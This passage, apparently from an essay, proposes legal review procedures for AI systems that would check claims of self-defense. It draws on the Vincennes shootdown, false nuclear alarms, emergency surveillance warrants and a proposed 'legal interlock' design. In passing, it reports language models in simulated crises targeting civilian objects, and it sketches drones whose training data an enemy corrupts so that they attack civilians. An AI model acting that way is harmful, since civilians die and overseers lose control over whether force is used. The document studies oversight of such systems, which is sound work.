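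Approving a theory in advance also carries a risk that rejecting one does not, because government lawyers will describe their next war in the approved theory's terms, as Rubinstein did when he borrowed Egan's rule and left out its limits. An approval should therefore mean only that the AI stops referring claims based on the theory for novelty. The AI would still have to check every condition, including necessity and proportionality, and refer the claim if a condition was missing or rested only on the word of the leader who wanted to attack. If the panel rejected a theory, the AI could simply refuse any claim that depended on it, and the government could ask the panel to reconsider while no attack was under way.

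## Deciding in minutes: Iran Air Flight 655 and false missile warnings

Even with members on call, a standing panel might need an hour to assemble, and some decisions to use force must be made in less than ten minutes. One of the best documented is the American warship *Vincennes*'s decision to shoot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data second by second, so investigators could compare it with what the crew reported.

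### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The *Vincennes* was a cruiser with Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once. The United States had sent warships to the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked one of these warships, the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement (orders on when they may fire), which made clear that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

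The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the July 4 weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners.

That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the *Vincennes* began shooting at the boats. It was still fighting them when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. The table uses the timeline from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Distances are in nautical miles.

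| Time | What the ship's system held | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, sending the civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 4,000 feet and climbing, at 40 miles | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | About 6,200 feet, at 34 miles; civilian code only | A sailor announces a military code linked to F-14s; an officer reports an F-14 to headquarters |
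| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, at 29 miles | The ship says it will fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but orders a warning first |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, at 20 miles | The captain holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet, at 15 to 16 miles | Soon afterwards, a sailor begins reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet and still climbing, at 10 miles | The captain has turned the firing key, and two missiles leave the ship |

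The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed everyone on board. The plane had climbed steadily since takeoff and stayed inside its assigned air corridor.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor who identified contacts used a separate device to read their codes, and he had to move its search area by hand. He left the search area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device could have picked up a military plane on the ground. The main system never recorded a military code from Flight 655.

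The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who passed on tactical information called out a descent whenever the voice circuit was free, although his own console should have shown a climb. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and his air-warfare officer, whose console could, relayed the reports without looking at it. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was far higher than that when the ship fired. The investigators traced one man's memory of the figure to the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

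Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that they had concluded this independently.

One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two men on the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, recalled identifying it as an airliner and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing them. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting military radar signals.

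### The officers who approved the shot

Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* made the final decision, but Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, had agreed three minutes earlier. Admiral Less was in roughly the position of a human reviewer receiving a referral from an AI system. He had authority over the captain and was far from the gunfire, but he had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. He received the conclusion that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, but not the radar data that cast doubt on it.

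Less ordered a warning, and the investigators praised him for it. The warnings gave the aircraft's course, speed and altitude but did not clearly identify which plane the ship was calling. The airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and probably weren't listening to the distress channel. The ship's crew treated the pilots' silence as suspicious, so the warnings added to the evidence against them.

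Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He held fire as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10, which gained him only about a minute and a half.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He noted that the aircraft could have attacked from its true altitude and that an attacker might use a civilian code or fly in an airline corridor.

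Crowe was right that no single reading could prove the aircraft harmless. But Rogers's reasons for firing included a military code, a descent and an increase in speed. The system had no record of a military code and showed the aircraft climbing, and the aircraft's speed barely changed in the last minute. Without those three reasons, he was left mainly with unanswered radio calls, the aircraft's closing course, the earlier warnings and the gunfight nearby. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

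Fogarty still found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, and recommended no discipline. The Pentagon planned to modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The self-defense claim at the United Nations

President Reagan invoked Article 51 the next day. In his letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1988), he said the *Vincennes*, while responding to the gunboats, had fired in self-defense at what its crew believed was a hostile military aircraft. On July 6 the United States told the UN Security Council (1988) that it had responded to an Iranian attack on forces operating lawfully in international waters.

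Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, answered at the Council on July 14. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1988) shows that he spent much of his speech on the aircraft's altitude, route and signals. He read out the crew's conversations with air traffic controllers to prove that the crew had the civilian code. He also objected that rules of engagement allowing ships to fire before an attack violated Article 51. Vice President George Bush replied that the warship had fired in self-defense and that Iran should not have sent an airliner into a battle zone, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bush Delivers the U.S. Case to the United Nations*.

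Both sides were therefore arguing about the familiar but disputed right to act against an imminent attack. A novelty detector with a good corpus would have found both the American theory and the objection to it, so there would have been no reason to refer the claim as new, even though the aircraft was an airliner.

Some of the government's early claims were wrong. Crowe first said the plane was diving, was flying faster than 500 miles per hour and was outside its corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. In 1992 Crowe also acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired. A corpus should therefore record the factual claims in an Article 51 letter as one government's account, because a system that treated them as settled would repeat that government's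 mistakes.

The UN Security Council did not rule on the self-defense claim. In Resolution 616 (1988), it expressed deep distress and stressed the need for a full explanation of the facts. Iran took the United States to the ICJ in May 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, so the Court never decided whether an honest mistake could excuse the attack. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

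### False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In three nuclear alarms, people had a little more time and used it better. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, but detecting it, checking the warning and sending orders take up most of that time, so a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

| Warning | Cause | Time and check |
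|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979: American screens showed a large Soviet attack | Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system | Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which saw no missiles, and ended the alarm in about six minutes |
| June 3, 1980: American screens showed changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A computer chip worth less than a dollar failed | Within minutes, officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors reported no launches |
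| September 26, 1983: Soviet satellites reported one American missile, then four more | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | Within minutes, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm; ground radar later saw nothing |

The American officers could check sensors that were independent of the faulty screens. Petrov had less evidence, because ground radar could not yet have detected any missiles. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. His guess was good, but an attack with a few missiles was still possible.

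Some invented numbers show why a second sensor is so valuable. Suppose that a real attack comes once in a thousand years, while the satellites raise one false alarm every year. When an alarm sounds, the odds that it is real are about 1 to 1,000. Now suppose that radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 10,000. If radar confirms the alarm, the odds become

(1 ÷ 1,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001) = 9.9

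or almost ten to one that the attack is real. If radar sees nothing when it should, the odds fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Checking a second source helps only if that source can be wrong independently of the first. On the *Vincennes*, several people repeated the same identification over the same circuit. Counting them as separate witnesses would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

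During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a decision about whether to use a nuclear weapon also depended on an uncertain fact. On October 27, 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Its officers had nuclear torpedoes and had been out of contact with Moscow for two days. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he believed the Americans were not attacking. He did not dispute that the submarine could defend itself if they were.

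### Whether emergencies produce new legal theories

In all five cases, people had to decide within minutes or hours whether an attack was happening. They did not need a new theory of self-defense to justify responding to a real one.

New theories have usually taken longer. Trump authorized force against drug cartels 42 days before the OLC finished its memo on the boat strikes. Power sent her letter about Syria more than six weeks after American strikes on ISIL began in Iraq. Rubinstein published his statement on Iran 52 days after the first strikes. Webster wrote his formula in the *Caroline* case more than three years after the raid.

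These dates show when governments finished or published their arguments, but lawyers may have given unwritten advice earlier. The sample is small, and the fast cases are famous because something went wrong. There are also some counterexamples.

The best example comes from September 11, 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. He had minutes to decide. The law was unsettled on whether a government may kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, and in 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that permitted it. Cheney's order concerned hijacked flights within the United States, so it didn't require a new theory about attacking another state. Still, it shows that an emergency can raise a hard legal question before anyone has prepared an answer.

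The second strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025 is a weaker counterexample. Admiral Bradley's lawyer had to answer a legal question quickly, but the question was how to treat shipwrecked people, which the law of war has long covered.

A future emergency could also involve a weapon whose effects no treaty or judgment has addressed. An unfamiliar cyber attack, for example, might leave a government unsure whether it had suffered an armed attack. The claim is therefore a useful presumption with exceptions. If a government gives an AI system a new theory and a deadline of minutes, the system should ask when the theory was written. The government could have sent a weeks-old theory to a reviewer earlier, but nobody has had time to examine one written that morning.

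Either answer is a reason for suspicion, but the danger may still be real. The system should first check whether a familiar, narrower rule would permit enough defense. For example, a country can usually shoot down an incoming missile without a new theory, and a reviewer can then study whether the country may bomb the people who launched it. If no familiar rule is enough, the government needs an emergency procedure agreed in advance.

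The human reviewer should also receive the evidence in a form that is quick to check:

- the raw track, including changes in height, speed and course, shown separately from the crew's reports
- the source and time of each identification, with a note if two reports came from the same sensor or person
- the best innocent explanation and the evidence for it, such as a late airline departure
- the last moment at which waiting would still leave an effective defense

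With this information, Admiral Less could have seen that the "F-14" identification came from one brief signal that was not in the main system. He might still have approved the shot, but he would have had a reason to question it. A legal opinion on imminence would not have helped him nearly as much.

### Interceptors and automatic counterattacks

When even a few minutes are too long, armed forces use automated defenses. The *Vincennes* had two close-in guns for destroying missiles that got past its other weapons. These guns use radar to find an incoming object, predict its path, fire, and correct their aim until the object is gone. On the day of the attack, one gun was broken. The other was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on, so it could not shoot by itself.

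Israel's Iron Dome applies a similar method to a larger area. It calculates where a rocket will land and normally ignores one heading for open ground. Necessity is relatively easy to judge because the rocket is already in flight and will hit people unless something stops it. Proportionality is easier too, since the interceptor usually destroys only the rocket.

The stakes are much higher when a machine shoots back at the source of an attack, because it may kill people in another country and start a war, perhaps after misidentifying who fired. Leys cites a survey that found more than 280 weapons with some degree of autonomy, though many of these cannot choose their own targets. He thinks such weapons could improve compliance with the law on starting wars if governments adopt the right rules. One reason for hope is that an unmanned vessel can wait longer before firing than the *Vincennes* could,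 because it has no crew at risk.

Deeks has considered how a government might authorize machines to start a war. She imagines a fleet of armed underwater drones that fire at the source of any attack. In one scenario, the drones mistake the peaceful passage of two warships for an attack and sink the ships. In another, an enemy corrupts the drones' training data, and they fire at a cruise ship and a naval center in a neighboring country.

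In her third scenario, one country's drone uses sonar to examine another country's drone, which jams the signal. The first drone treats the jamming as hostile and fires a warning shot, and the second replies with missiles. Neither government decided to fight. The scenario also shows that machine-speed decisions can involve legal judgments as well as facts, in this case the judgment that jamming justifies a warning shot. But the programmers made that judgment months earlier, when a reviewer could have examined it.

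### Deeks's standard of care

Deeks asks whether a state breaks international law when it uses force because of a mistake. On a strict reading of Article 51, the right of self-defense exists only "if an armed attack occurs", so a state would be responsible for any mistake, however careful it had been. She notes that after Flight 655 the United States suggested it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact. Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree.

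Deeks tentatively proposes a middle course in which a state must act in good faith and its actions must be objectively reasonable, judged by what it knew at the time. If the state uses an autonomous system, it should train the system on good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether it can comply with the law. She would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break it, and trials against an opposing system. If governments think this is more than a reasonableness standard requires, she suggests that they adopt an "abundance of caution" standard that does require it.

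Deeks's standard is more useful than asking only whether the last person in the chain acted sensibly. Rogers may have acted reasonably on the reports he received, as Fogarty found. But the United States had also sent him to a crowded air corridor in a ship whose main display could not show whether an aircraft was climbing. Deeks's standard would also cover the display's design.

The weakness of her standard is that a government could complete every test and still face a situation nobody had imagined. The government's lawyers could also stretch the vague word "reasonable." Strict responsibility would be simpler and would give victims a better claim to compensation. It might also make a government hesitate to use an interceptor that would save lives, though some hesitation is desirable with machines that can start wars.

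### Machine lawyers

Roscini thinks AI may help identify incoming attacks, but he is much more doubtful about using it to judge the response. He distinguishes between systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend an action. Aegis mostly described the situation. To predict an attack, an AI would need relevant past cases to learn from, and there have been few real attacks on warships. To recommend firing, it would also have to judge whether any alternative could still work. Roscini argues that even if programmers could encode necessity and proportionality, doing so would bring as many problems as benefits.

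Frank Coppersmith, an Air Force reserve colonel and lawyer who also ran a software company, was more optimistic in about 2019. In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, he argues that human lawyers cannot keep up with weapons that act in milliseconds, and notes that cyber defenses already respond before any commander can look at the attack. He wants the Air Force to build a legal AI and connect it to its weapons. The AI could learn from records of the more than 20,000 combat flights a year over Iraq and Syria, including their results and the rules of engagement in force. If the rules changed, every weapon could receive the new ones at once.

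Coppersmith would keep people involved in some decisions. His legal AI would flag missing or conflicting authority for people to evaluate, and the weapons would refer exceptions to humans. He also admits that when a system does something unexpected, its users may not know whether it is a clever solution or a mistake.

He is right about speed. If software may fire within a second, a lawyer who needs ten minutes cannot check each shot, so the legal limits have to be built into the software. Language models have also improved a lot since he wrote, which makes a machine lawyer more plausible. But the training data he describes come mostly from wars already under way. An AI would learn a lot from them about choosing targets but little about whether a country may start fighting.

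A machine lawyer on the *Vincennes* would also have had the wrong facts if it had relied on the crew's reports. Even an excellent lawyer might have approved the shot if told that a hostile F-14 was diving at the ship and ignoring warnings. If the AI had read the radar data, it could have told the captain that the aircraft was climbing and that the main system had never received a military code from it. That warning would have taken a second or two and required no legal reasoning.

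Roscini's caution and Coppersmith's proposal are therefore compatible. A machine can apply a settled, narrow rule at high speed and look for contradictions in the facts. It should not approve a new theory at that speed, because new theories are the exceptions Coppersmith would send to a person.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

A person who reviews a machine's advice may simply accept it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The officers on the *Vincennes* did the opposite, trusting one another over a machine that was right. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery near Kuwait wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

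Recent experiments suggest that this problem is common, though its size varies. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to judge tissue samples with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but they switched from correct answers to wrong ones at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

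*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Kahn, is closer to military decisions. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either an AI or a human. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The effect leveled off among people who knew more. This supports training reviewers thoroughly, because a short introduction to AI might make them trust it too much.

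Neither study tested lawyers deciding whether to start a war. Such a lawyer might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or might be more afraid of blocking a real defense. An armed force could find out by inserting wrong advice into exercises and recording how often its reviewers catch it.

The quality of the advice matters too. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. All three models sometimes targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. These were older, general-purpose models, so we can infer little from these rates about current military systems. But the results show why a reviewer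 should not treat a model's recommendation as neutral evidence.

It could help to have the reviewer look at the raw data and write down a first judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. If the two differed, a second person could check the disputed fact. This might add a minute, so it would suit a missile warning better than a rocket seconds from impact.

### A target every 86 seconds

In the 2026 war on Iran, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, less than half the time Rogers had to consider a single aircraft.

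One lawyer reviewing the targets as they came would have had less than a minute and a half for each. At ten minutes per target, the review would have taken about 167 hours of work, which would have required seven lawyers working around the clock. Even ten minutes would leave little time to question the intelligence.

The rate of strikes does not show how long the reviews took, since armed forces can prepare target lists weeks or months in advance. Preparing early leaves more time for legal review, but the facts may change before the strike. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Whatever the cause, a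 lawyer who approved an old file could not have known what was in the building on the day of the strike unless somebody had checked again.

These reviews mostly concern how to fight a war, including whether each target is military. Whether the United States could lawfully start the war was a single question, and a reviewer could have answered it while the campaign was still being planned. Once the strikes began, a reviewer with 86 seconds per target could at best have caught an obvious mistake.

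## Acting first and reviewing afterwards: the model of emergency warrants

When a decision cannot wait for a reviewer, a government can have someone check it afterwards. Surveillance law in the United States and Britain allows this. An intelligence agency normally needs independent approval before it taps a phone, but the call it wants to hear may take place before anyone can give that approval. In such cases, officials can start the tap at once but must justify it to a judge within days.

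### Seven days in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a secret court that approves electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. A judge must normally find probable cause to believe that the target is one or the other before the surveillance begins. In an emergency the attorney general may authorize it without an order, on four conditions that appear in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*:

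1. The attorney general reasonably determines that the surveillance has to begin before the government could obtain an order with due diligence.
2. The attorney general also reasonably determines that the facts would support an ordinary order.
3. The attorney general or a representative tells a judge of the court about the decision when making it.
4. The government applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.

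The surveillance must end when the agency has the information it wanted, the judge denies the application, or seven days pass without an order, whichever comes first. If no order follows, the government may not use the results in any court or other official proceeding. It also may not use or disclose what it learned about an American without that person's consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. The government may appeal a denial.

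The second condition matters most for self-defense because it means an emergency changes only the timing. The attorney general may act before a judge rules but must apply the same legal test the judge will apply, so the power does not permit surveillance that the law would not ordinarily allow.

Use of the power rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By early 2003, when the deadline was 72 hours, Attorney General John Ashcroft had authorized more than 170 emergency searches, compared with 47 by his predecessors in twenty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout* reported more than 1,000 FISA applications in 2002, including the emergency ones.

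For decades, the court refused very few applications. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it rejected 21 in roughly its first forty years, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017. These figures do not show how many refusals followed an emergency authorization. The U.S. Code requires the government to count those refusals separately in its reports to Congress.

Even the overall totals depend on which office compiles them. The Department of Justice notes in its report for 2025 that its statistics cover final applications, whereas the courts' administrative office counts proposed ones. A proposal that the government drops because a judge has doubts may therefore be missing from the department's figures.

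### Three working days in Britain

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) normally requires two decisions before an agency can intercept communications. A secretary of state, or in some cases a Scottish minister, decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve that decision. If the minister considers the need urgent, the warrant can take effect before a commissioner approves it. Under section 24, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*, the minister must then inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse. The same deadline applies to urgent warrants for equipment interference, the legal term for hacking into a device.

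If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the minister cannot renew it. The agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. After considering any arguments from the minister and the agency, the commissioner may order the agency to destroy the material it obtained or restrict how it uses or keeps it. The minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to review the decision about the material, but not to reverse the refusal. Whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, as does anything it could not practicably stop.

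The commissioners' office, IPCO, publishes yearly figures. These are from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025):

| Type of warrant | Approved in 2024 | Urgent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 (9 percent) | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (19 percent) | 8 |

The report does not separate refusals of urgent warrants from other refusals. Even if all nine refusals concerned urgent warrants, commissioners would have refused only about 1 percent of the urgent ones. That could mean that the agencies prepare their cases carefully or that the commissioners are lenient. Across all the powers they supervise, the commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases. They approved most of these after the applicant explained or revised the request, so the review had some influence beyond the refusals.

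### What carries over to the use of force

Several features of these laws would suit an AI system that has to act before a full review. A named official takes responsibility for the emergency and tells the reviewer immediately. The permission expires automatically, so the government gains nothing by delaying its application. The reviewer applies the ordinary legal test and can stop any action still under way.

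This remedy does not carry over to airstrikes. An agency that loses its case can delete a recording, although its officers will remember what they heard. A panel that rejects an airstrike a week later cannot reverse any deaths, and the other country may already have retaliated. Review afterwards is therefore a reasonable main safeguard for actions that do little harm if mistaken, but for a strike on another country it can only supplement a check beforehand.

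The deadlines are also too long for the use of force. A British warrant issued on a Friday can run until the end of Wednesday without a commissioner's approval. At the pace of the 2026 bombing of Iran, an American-style limit of seven days would allow some 7,000 strikes. Emergency permission for force should cover a single action and expire within hours. Governments can also extend deadlines when a crisis makes them inconvenient. During the pandemic in 2020, Britain temporarily moved its deadline from the third working day to the ninth.

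The British rule that earlier acts stay lawful rightly protects an officer who relied on a warrant in good faith. But no national reviewer can make an unlawful attack lawful under the UN Charter, so a panel should answer separately whether the officials behaved reasonably and whether the attack was legal.

FISA's ban on using the results removes much of the benefit of declaring an unjustified emergency. This ban has no exact equivalent for force, but a panel could end the rest of the operation, suspend the AI's permission to take that type of action, and publish its reasons. The government could also promise beforehand to compensate victims, as Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive war. These measures would not undo the damage, but they might persuade an official who was unsure of the evidence to wait for better information.

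A reviewer also needs the records. After an inspection in November 2023, IPCO asked the British Foreign Office for documents that the office had cited in applications for secret activities overseas. The foreign secretary refused in July 2024, saying that they fell outside the commissioner's remit. No public authority had ever denied the commissioner a document before. He got them from a new foreign secretary in September, after formally demanding them under his legal powers. A panel reviewing an attack could not wait ten months for records, so the AI should send the panel a sealed copy of the evidence, the legal argument and the human answers at the time of the action.

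### Article 51's duty to report

International law already has a form of after-the-fact reporting, the Article 51 letter. It resembles the notice that an attorney general gives a FISA judge, but the Security Council need not decide whether the self-defense claim is valid, and the state's permission to act does not expire if the Council stays silent.

Failing to report carries no penalty either. In the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the ICJ treated a missing report only as possible evidence that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defense. Even this may have encouraged states to report. Sievers and Daws count 16 cases of reporting in the 40 years before the judgment and 79 in the 33 years after it. They say nobody can know how much of the increase the judgment caused, and governments may also have had more uses of force to report.

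A government could help enforce the duty domestically by making the AI's emergency permission lapse unless the government sends the letter to the Council within, say, 48 hours. The letter would have to state the same theory the AI received. The American justification for the Iran war changed between the March letter and the April statement, and a sealed record would show which argument the government had relied on when it attacked.

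### Three paths for a claim of self-defense

The procedure below combines the two surveillance laws and the cases in earlier sections, but no source proposes it as a whole. It sorts claims by what is uncertain about them. Urgency affects how quickly people must answer, but it does not move a claim to an easier path.

| Path | What it covers | Default until somebody answers | Who may override the default on the record |
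|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | Listed responses, such as intercepting an incoming missile | Act | The officer on watch may stop the response, but nobody may extend the list during an attack |
| Duty review | An accepted theory with uncertain facts | Hold, while listed defenses continue | The defense minister or a deputy named beforehand, by a signed order for one action |
| Full review | A new theory, or a disputed one on which the panel has not ruled | Refuse | The head of government, by a signed order to people; the AI still refuses |

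Suppose missiles are falling on a port. Interceptors fire without new approval because a panel approved that response in peacetime. The government also wants to destroy the battery that launched the missiles, and it believes a neighboring country's army operates it. Defending against an attack in progress is a familiar self-defense theory, but the army may not have fired the missiles, since an armed group could have captured the battery.

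That request goes to a duty officer and a duty lawyer, both on call at all hours. The officer checks the radar data and the identification of the launcher. The lawyer decides whether the strike would be necessary and proportionate if the officer is right. The AI acts only if both approve, and waits if they disagree or cannot be reached. The minister may settle a disagreement about the facts, but must sign the order and notify the panel at the same time. The permission then lasts perhaps 24 hours, or less if the panel rejects it sooner.

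Suppose the government also asks to bomb ministries in the neighbor's capital, arguing that an old war between the two countries never ended. If that theory isn't in the corpus, the request must wait for the panel's review, even during a missile attack. The interceptors and any approved strike on the battery continue in the meantime.

Old but disputed theories, such as preventive war, need the same treatment as novel ones, because a duty lawyer cannot settle them in the middle of the night. The AI should refuse to act on such a theory unless the panel has accepted it in an advance ruling.

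The hardest case for this procedure is a real attack that no familiar rule covers well enough and that people cannot stop without the AI, as some cyber attacks might be. A government could reasonably want a narrow exception that lets the AI disable the attacking system for a few hours, with the head of government's signature and immediate notice to the panel. Retaliation would still have to wait for review. The exception could be abused, but without it, a government that feared being left defenseless would probably entirely remove the AI's power to refuse.

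### A legal interlock for the first path

A response approved in advance needs software that applies the approval exactly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) presents a design for such software, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA starts from legal documents that pair ordinary text with clauses a computer can execute. For a military system, these documents include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the plan for each mission.

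A component called the legal interlock compares every proposed action with the clauses before the AI can carry it out. It gives one of four verdicts:

- "Allow" lets the action proceed.
- "Deny" blocks it.
- "Escalate" sends it to a responsible person.
- "Forward" passes the question to another designated control system.

The interlock only applies what people have already approved. A machine-learning component may deny an action or request another approval, but it can never turn a denial into permission. The interlock records the verdict, the time, the version of the clause and a digital fingerprint of the data so that an investigator can later check what happened.

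Under a hypothetical clause for interceptors, the interlock would allow a shot only if two independent sensors tracked the object, its predicted path ended in a populated area, and it was flying faster than any airliner. The last condition would have ruled out firing at Flight 655. If an object failed any condition, the decision would go to the duty officer.

Military systems often lose contact with their commanders, so AULA puts some clauses on a chip inside the machine. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on the drone and two on the control system, which checks the drone's records when the link returns. An order withdrawing permission also can't reach the drone until then. In the meantime, only the limits in the mission plan restrain the drone, and its authority lapses when it reaches them. An armed system would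 therefore need very short time limits.

AULA would need one change for self-defense. The list of approved attacks should stay fixed until both the government and the panel approve a new version. AULA's clauses can apply the law as it stands at the time of each act, which suits a bank that must follow new regulations but would let a government expand the list by rewriting its own policy. AULA's conjunction clause could enforce the joint approval, because it blocks an action until several separately controlled interlocks allow it. Blycha and colleagues suggest using this clause to require approval from both a commander and a legal officer for certain attacks, which would also suit the second path.

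The evidence for this kind of design is still indirect. Blycha and colleagues cite two researchers' test of a similar layer of fixed rules outside the model, built for government advice services. The layer improved all four models tested, across about 12,600 scored answers, but the researchers recommended it only for single answers to questions and excluded systems that act on their own. AULA itself still needs testing, and its designers leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also accept that a clause cannot restrain behavior its drafters failed to consider, which is a good reason to limit the first path to a few narrow responses.

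### When to hold and when to act

For the second path, a simple calculation can help a government choose its defaults before a crisis. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, M the harm of a mistaken strike and L the harm the attack would do. Let d be the share of L that acting now would prevent and waiting would not. Acting causes harm M if the alarm is false, and holding allows harm Ld if it is real. The AI should therefore hold if

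(1 − q)M > qLd

In an example with invented numbers, a mistaken strike does 100 units of harm, the attack would do 300, and acting now would prevent a quarter of that, so Ld = 75. If the chance of a real attack, q, is 20 percent, acting has an expected harm of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and holding has one of 0.2 × 75 = 15, so the AI holds. At 90 percent, the expected harm is 10 for acting and 67.5 for holding, so the AI acts, provided the duty officer and lawyer approve. The two expected harms are equal at q = 100 ÷ 175, or about 57 percent.

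| Response | q | M | d | Harm of acting | Harm of holding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on the launcher | 0.2 | 100 | 0.25 | 80 | 15 | Hold |
| Strike on the launcher | 0.9 | 100 | 0.25 | 10 | 67.5 | Act |
| Interceptor over open sea | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 15 | Act |
| Strike that could start a larger war | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 100 | 67.5 | Hold |
| Strike that can wait ten minutes | 0.9 | 100 | 0.03 | 10 | 8.1 | Hold |

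Interception changes the answer because a wasted interceptor costs money but usually hurts nobody. With M = 2, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 3 percent, so a panel can approve interception in advance. This argument fails if the object might be an airliner, because M is then very large.

The last row shows why it is worth finding out how long a decision can wait. Even when an attack is 90 percent certain, the AI should wait for a ten-minute check if the delay would reduce the possible protection by only 3 percent.

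The formula only helps to decide whether to wait for more facts about a theory that reviewers have accepted. It cannot establish whether a strike is lawful. A 57 percent chance of attack is not a legal standard of imminence, and great danger does not make a new theory acceptable.

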